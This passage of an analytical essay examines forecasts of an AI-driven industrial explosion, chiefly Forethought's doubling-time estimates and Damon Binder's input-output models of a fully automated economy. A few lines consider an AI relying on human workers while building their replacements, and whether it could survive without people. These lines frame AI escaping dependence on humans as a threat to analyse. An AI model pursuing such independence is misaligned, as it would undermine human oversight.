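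The evidence for this acceleration is weaker than the evidence for the first doubling. The figures for chips and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who measured cumulative research spending, not units produced. Forethought assumes research would grow in step with the number of robots. It is also hard to tell how much of a fall in cost comes from producing more, because production and research both grow over time. FANUC's output doubled more than five times without growing visibly faster, although weak demand was one reason.

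Cheaper machines would not necessarily be quicker to build, either. Suppose learning cut the payback time to one week, but new factories still took three months to start producing. By the formula for construction delays, capital would double only about once a month. Weekly doublings would also require faster construction, shipping and testing. For example, a 5,000-hour durability test of a reducer takes about 30 weeks, enough time for 30 doublings at that pace.

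### Flies, rats and the fastest possible doubling

Forethought uses biology to estimate the fastest doubling time that technology might eventually allow. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains and can act on what they sense. At 29°C they grow from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore consider doublings in days or weeks possible. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for weekly doublings.

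Animals show that complex things can copy themselves this quickly, but they are weak evidence that anyone could build an industrial system that does. A fruit fly eats food that other organisms have already made, so in the terms of the NASA study it imports many of its most complicated materials. It also makes only more flies, while an industrial replicator would have to make chips, machine tools and power stations as well. Forethought suggests that the replicators might build whatever an AI instructed them to, but acknowledges that nobody can program a fruit fly to do this. Evolution may also have missed faster designs, so biology doesn't set a firm limit in either direction.

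Forethought also checks whether the supply of sunlight would stop robots from doubling that fast. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Five per cent of that could power 10¹⁴ robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human body uses. Since people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when the note appeared, production could grow a billionfold. The doubling time would then fall from a year to a few days if *k* is 5, a few hours if *k* is 3, and less than a second if *k* is 1. The last figure shows how far the calculation extrapolates the learning curves.

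Counting from the number of humanoids exaggerates the room for growth. The factories, mines and power stations that robots need already exist on a large scale and could not grow a billionfold. According to the note, world energy use could grow only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the whole industrial system grew by that much with *k* at 3, the doubling time would fall to two and a half to five weeks. With *k* at 5, it would still be two to three months. Both estimates assume that every kind of capital improves at the same rate. Forethought warns that a single kind could hold back the rest if it improved more slowly and nothing else could replace it.

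## Binder's calculation from input-output tables

Forethought's payback calculation treats all capital as a single quantity, so it cannot show whether one slow industry would hold back the others. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, addresses this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series from 2026. He divides the US economy into 398 industries and asks how fast they could all grow together if machines did all the work and all output went into making more machines, buildings and power plants. With today's technology, output could double about once a year, although the economy would need several years to reach that pace.

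### Input-output tables

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting might give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, while the entry for aircraft makers gives the aluminium they use. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could rearm for a war with the Soviet Union.

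The US government surveys businesses for these tables every five years, and the latest set covers 2017. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns, worth about $27 trillion in all. Binder adds roads, water systems and other public infrastructure that businesses depend on, which brings the total to about $34 trillion.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. His method is easiest to understand in an economy that makes only machines and power plants, where nothing wears out and materials are free.

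| Output | Machines it ties up | Power plants it ties up |
|---|---|---|
| One machine a year | 1 | 0.5 |
| One power plant a year | 2 | 1 |

Suppose this economy makes two machines and one power plant a year. Making the machines ties up two machines and one plant, and making the plant ties up another two machines and one plant, so the economy needs four machines and two plants. Each year it makes half as many machines and plants as it already has. If new capital starts work at once, the growth rate is 0.5 a year and the economy doubles every 0.693 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years. No other mix could grow faster for long, because an economy that made more machines per plant would soon have too few plants to run them.

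With hundreds of industries, finding the best mix takes some algebra. Let *x* be the list of yearly outputs and *B* the table of capital tied up per unit of output. The economy then uses capital *Bx*, and everything grows at the same rate *g* when

*x* = *g* *Bx*.

For this to hold, *B* must multiply every output in the list by the same number, 1/*g*, which is an eigenvalue of the table. In the example, the eigenvalue is 2 because outputs of two and one require stocks of four and two, so the growth rate is 1/2. A table can have several eigenvalues, but only the largest corresponds to a mix that an economy could produce, with no negative outputs.

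If making one power plant a year tied up three plants instead of one, the largest eigenvalue would rise to about 3.4, growth would fall to 0.29 a year and doubling would take 2.4 years, even though machines would be as easy to make as before. The economy would also have to make about 1.2 plants for every machine, up from one for every two machines. Halving the number of machines tied up in making a machine would then cut the doubling time by only 2 per cent. Even if making machines tied up no machines or plants at all, growth could not exceed 0.33 a year, because the economy would still have to make plants.

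Binder's full version also subtracts the materials that industries use up and the output that replaces worn-out capital:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *g* *Bx*,

where *A* is the table of materials and *D* the table of replacements. If a fifth of every product in the first example went into making other products, and a tenth of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 a year.

### How fast the American economy could copy itself

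If labour is free and plants run their current hours, Binder finds a maximum growth rate of 0.61 a year, which means doubling every 1.1 years. Binder then adds robots and computers as two more industries to account for their cost. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four workers, and $425,000 of data-centre equipment does the mental work of about 130. Including these costs lowers the maximum growth rate to 0.56 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years.

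The table shows how the yearly growth rate depends on these costs and on how hard the plants run.

| How plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing priced in | Both ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity on existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year, with no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

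Binder expects an economy of robots to fall between the last two rows. At a growth rate of 0.79 a year, it would double every ten and a half months.

Robots would make up only 1.4 per cent of this economy's output and data centres 0.5 per cent. Robots are similarly a small part of the capital at FANUC. Construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent.

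In the table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, though Binder writes in the August article that even a rise that large would not affect growth significantly. The cost of computing is also uncertain by more than a factor of ten, because it depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, $425,000 of equipment would replace 1.3 workers instead of 130. At $70,000 a year per worker, the equipment would take nearly five years to pay for itself, compared with about 17 days in the central case. Binder expects the cost of computing to keep falling, which would make this a temporary problem.

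Construction delays slow growth but leave the doubling time under two years. If the average delay is six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment, the 0.79 falls to 0.66, and doubling takes just over a year. If the average delay is two years for buildings and six months for equipment, doubling takes a year and a half. Consumption would slow growth too. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

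### Methods chosen for robots

These results assume that every industry keeps its present methods and replaces people with robots. In Part 3, Binder lets the methods change but still uses only technology that exists or once existed. The central estimate is then a doubling time of four to eight months.

Binder is most confident about removing what only people need, such as offices, personnel departments and drivers' cabs. If these were removed and construction were as fast as the best current examples, growth would reach 0.88 a year. AI could also bring average plants closer to the best ones, and industries could use more labour and less equipment once robot labour is cheap.

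Another gain comes from building shorter-lived machines. A machine with a 30-year life makes sense today, when the money tied up in it could earn about 5 per cent a year elsewhere. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years, and a machine built at the start would contribute almost nothing to it. A cheaper machine that wore out sooner would be a better investment. Together, the four changes give a growth rate of about 1.3 a year, or a doubling time of six and a half months.

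Older production methods could also shorten the doubling time. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per tonne of steel. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could therefore suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. For 97 products similar enough to compare across the decades, Binder calculates which year's method supports the fastest growth. Using these methods together with three of the four changes gives a doubling time of four and a half to five months.

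The evidence for these gains is weaker than the evidence for annual doubling. Binder needs to know how companies would respond if labour cost 92 per cent less, but economists have measured how they respond to small changes in wages. The fastest results also depend on how much lighter each kind of equipment could be. For this, Binder uses estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that are not based on measurements.

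### The slow start

Today's economy makes too few machines to grow this fast at first. Part 2 begins with a simple case in which investors spend a fixed share of GDP on a separate, fully automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they spend 13 per cent of GDP, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they spend 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about twelve years. The difference is only about seven years because an automated economy that starts 130 times smaller needs seven more doublings, and each takes about a year.

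Binder then models the change across 71 industries, keeping people's consumption at today's level. In the model, a planner chooses at every moment what to make and where to invest. If new capital starts work immediately, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Utilities, which Binder uses as a measure of energy production, grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand.

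| Utilities output compared with today | Years needed at current operating hours | Years needed running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The table leaves out construction delays. With a six-month delay and half of output reinvested, an economy running around the clock takes 4.3 years to double its utilities output and another 2.3 years to double it again. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent makes no difference, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings for their materials saves a few months at most, because the majority are homes or still in use.

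In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, broadly in line with Epoch AI's forecast for humanoids. This may be too fast, because the model assumes full automation from the first day and a planner who makes no mistakes. Real investors would hesitate, and robots would have to learn to build factories. But the economy may already have shifted towards making machines by the time AI can do all this work.

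During the build-out, Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction labour, and thinks that more people could work in factories. An AI could therefore rely most heavily on human workers while it was building their replacements.

### Why energy is the tightest limit

Part 4 looks more closely at what limits growth. For each industry, Binder calculates how long it would have to run to make all of its own product needed to duplicate its capital. For electricity, this is the time a power plant needs to generate the power used to build another like it, including the power used to make the steel and machinery. If that takes *T* years, the economy cannot keep growing faster than 1/*T* a year, just as the plants in the two-good example limited growth to a third a year.

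| Industry | Payback time with current energy sources | Payback time with solar power replacing fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With current energy sources, the energy industries have only slightly longer payback times than other industries. The whole economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year before construction delays, and making energy free would raise that only to about 1.5, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. With solar power, electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy could grow at 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months.

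Today's solar panels take a long time to generate the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder sketches a much lighter system that lasts one year. Its panels are thin plastic films stapled to the ground, which use light-absorbing crystals called perovskites. Its batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron. With storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines, the system could take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. If the calculation also includes the factories that build the system and the time they take to build, energy supply could double every 16 days.

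Nobody has built such a system. One of the battery's catalysts has run for only hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last a year. The 16-day figure also covers only the energy supply. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles could take longer to multiply, because they depend on longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

### Whether machines could do all the work

As with Forethought's estimate, no existing factory tests the central premise, that machines could do all the work in every industry. Every large industry in the 2017 tables employed people, and Binder's calculation assumes that robots replace them.

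Binder argues that AI able to do any remote job could also control a robot, and that robot hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks for hands. These examples are good evidence that machines can do skilled work under competent control, but weaker evidence that they could do every job cheaply for years, since operators accept slow and expensive equipment when the alternative is sending a person into a radioactive room.

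Vasco Grilo raised a related objection when reposting *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview by Moorhouse (2026). Grilo thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder would probably accept part of this, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit forecasts that full automation will not happen, and allows that they may be right.

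Some tasks may resist automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. When their model stops automating new tasks, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could do the tasks that machines can't. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks.

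Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, so this reply covers roughly the first four or five years at full speed. It also assumes that the freed workers have the right skills and can get to where the work is. Lee's example of a mine in Chile that needs someone on site for 1 per cent of its work shows how hard that could be. Even if Binder is right, an economy could grow 20-fold while still depending on people, so rapid growth would be a poor sign that an AI could survive without them.

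### American methods, imports and raw materials

The 2017 tables describe factories designed around human workers, and Binder considers them a conservative guide to what robots could do. The results do not seem to be specific to the United States. A coarser calculation for 18 industrial countries gave broadly similar growth rates, apart from Ireland and Britain, where Binder found problems with the data.

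Imports are harder to deal with, because Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, which in effect assumes that it could make everything it now imports by American methods and at American costs. The same problem affects the other countries, because they import too. If a vital machine comes mainly from a few foreign suppliers, American data contain little about what it takes to build the factory that makes it.

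Metals would probably slow growth only slightly. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about as much again, or 800 million tonnes. Companies would have to mine poorer ore, which takes more equipment per tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the equipment needed per tonne would rise two to three times for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, and about 1.5 times for iron. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. Copper could become a serious problem if the economy grew tenfold, as ore grades neared the point where the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses.

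Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about half of its recoverable oil, leaving about 1,500 billion barrels. Doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and increasing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* says the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's GDP. Binder's figures support that for oil, but they also suggest that an economy could switch to other energy sources and keep growing. At the costs expected in 2030, growth would be 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed,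 so the solar figure is too high.

### Regulation

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts it could stop one. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another. If the United States held back alone, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, and if both held back, they would still have to stop every other country. The gains from going ahead would be large. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. Forethought, summarizing the same interview with Binder, also describes restraint as unstable under competition.

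This argument is strongest once many countries can build the robots and the AI that controls them. Before then, governments might slow everyone by restricting a few essential supplies, such as advanced chips. A delay of a few years would also matter more than Binder's phrase "a rounding error" suggests, because researchers could use it to make AI systems safer.

### Scarce equipment behind the dollar figures

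A table in dollars may hide a bottleneck in one specialized kind of machine. One reader of the series thought cutting-edge chip production was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that chips account for only a small share of the capital needed, and that starting more plants at once can make up for long waits, much as Davidson argued about mines. But Binder had not studied chips in detail and acknowledged that a broader industry category could be hiding the problem.

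The data make this hard to rule out. The tables list purchases for 398 industries but amounts of capital for only about 70, so the calculation assumes that a maker of precision gears needs as much capital per dollar of sales as the average machinery maker. The data also sort capital into only about 60 types, and one of them, metalworking machinery, covers everything from ordinary presses to specialised grinders. In the two-good example, recording that a power plant ties up one plant when it ties up three would make the doubling time look like 1.4 years instead of 2.4.

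Coarser data can make growth look slower. Using 71 industries instead of 398 lowers Binder's growth rate with free labour from 0.61 to 0.57. But both versions use the same capital figures, so comparing them cannot show the effect of differences in capital within each of those 70 or so industries.

As with reducers, scarce equipment matters most in the first few doublings, before new plants can make more of it. A factory may have to wait more than a year for a machine that accounts for a tiny share of its spending, but that delay would have little effect in a model based only on spending.
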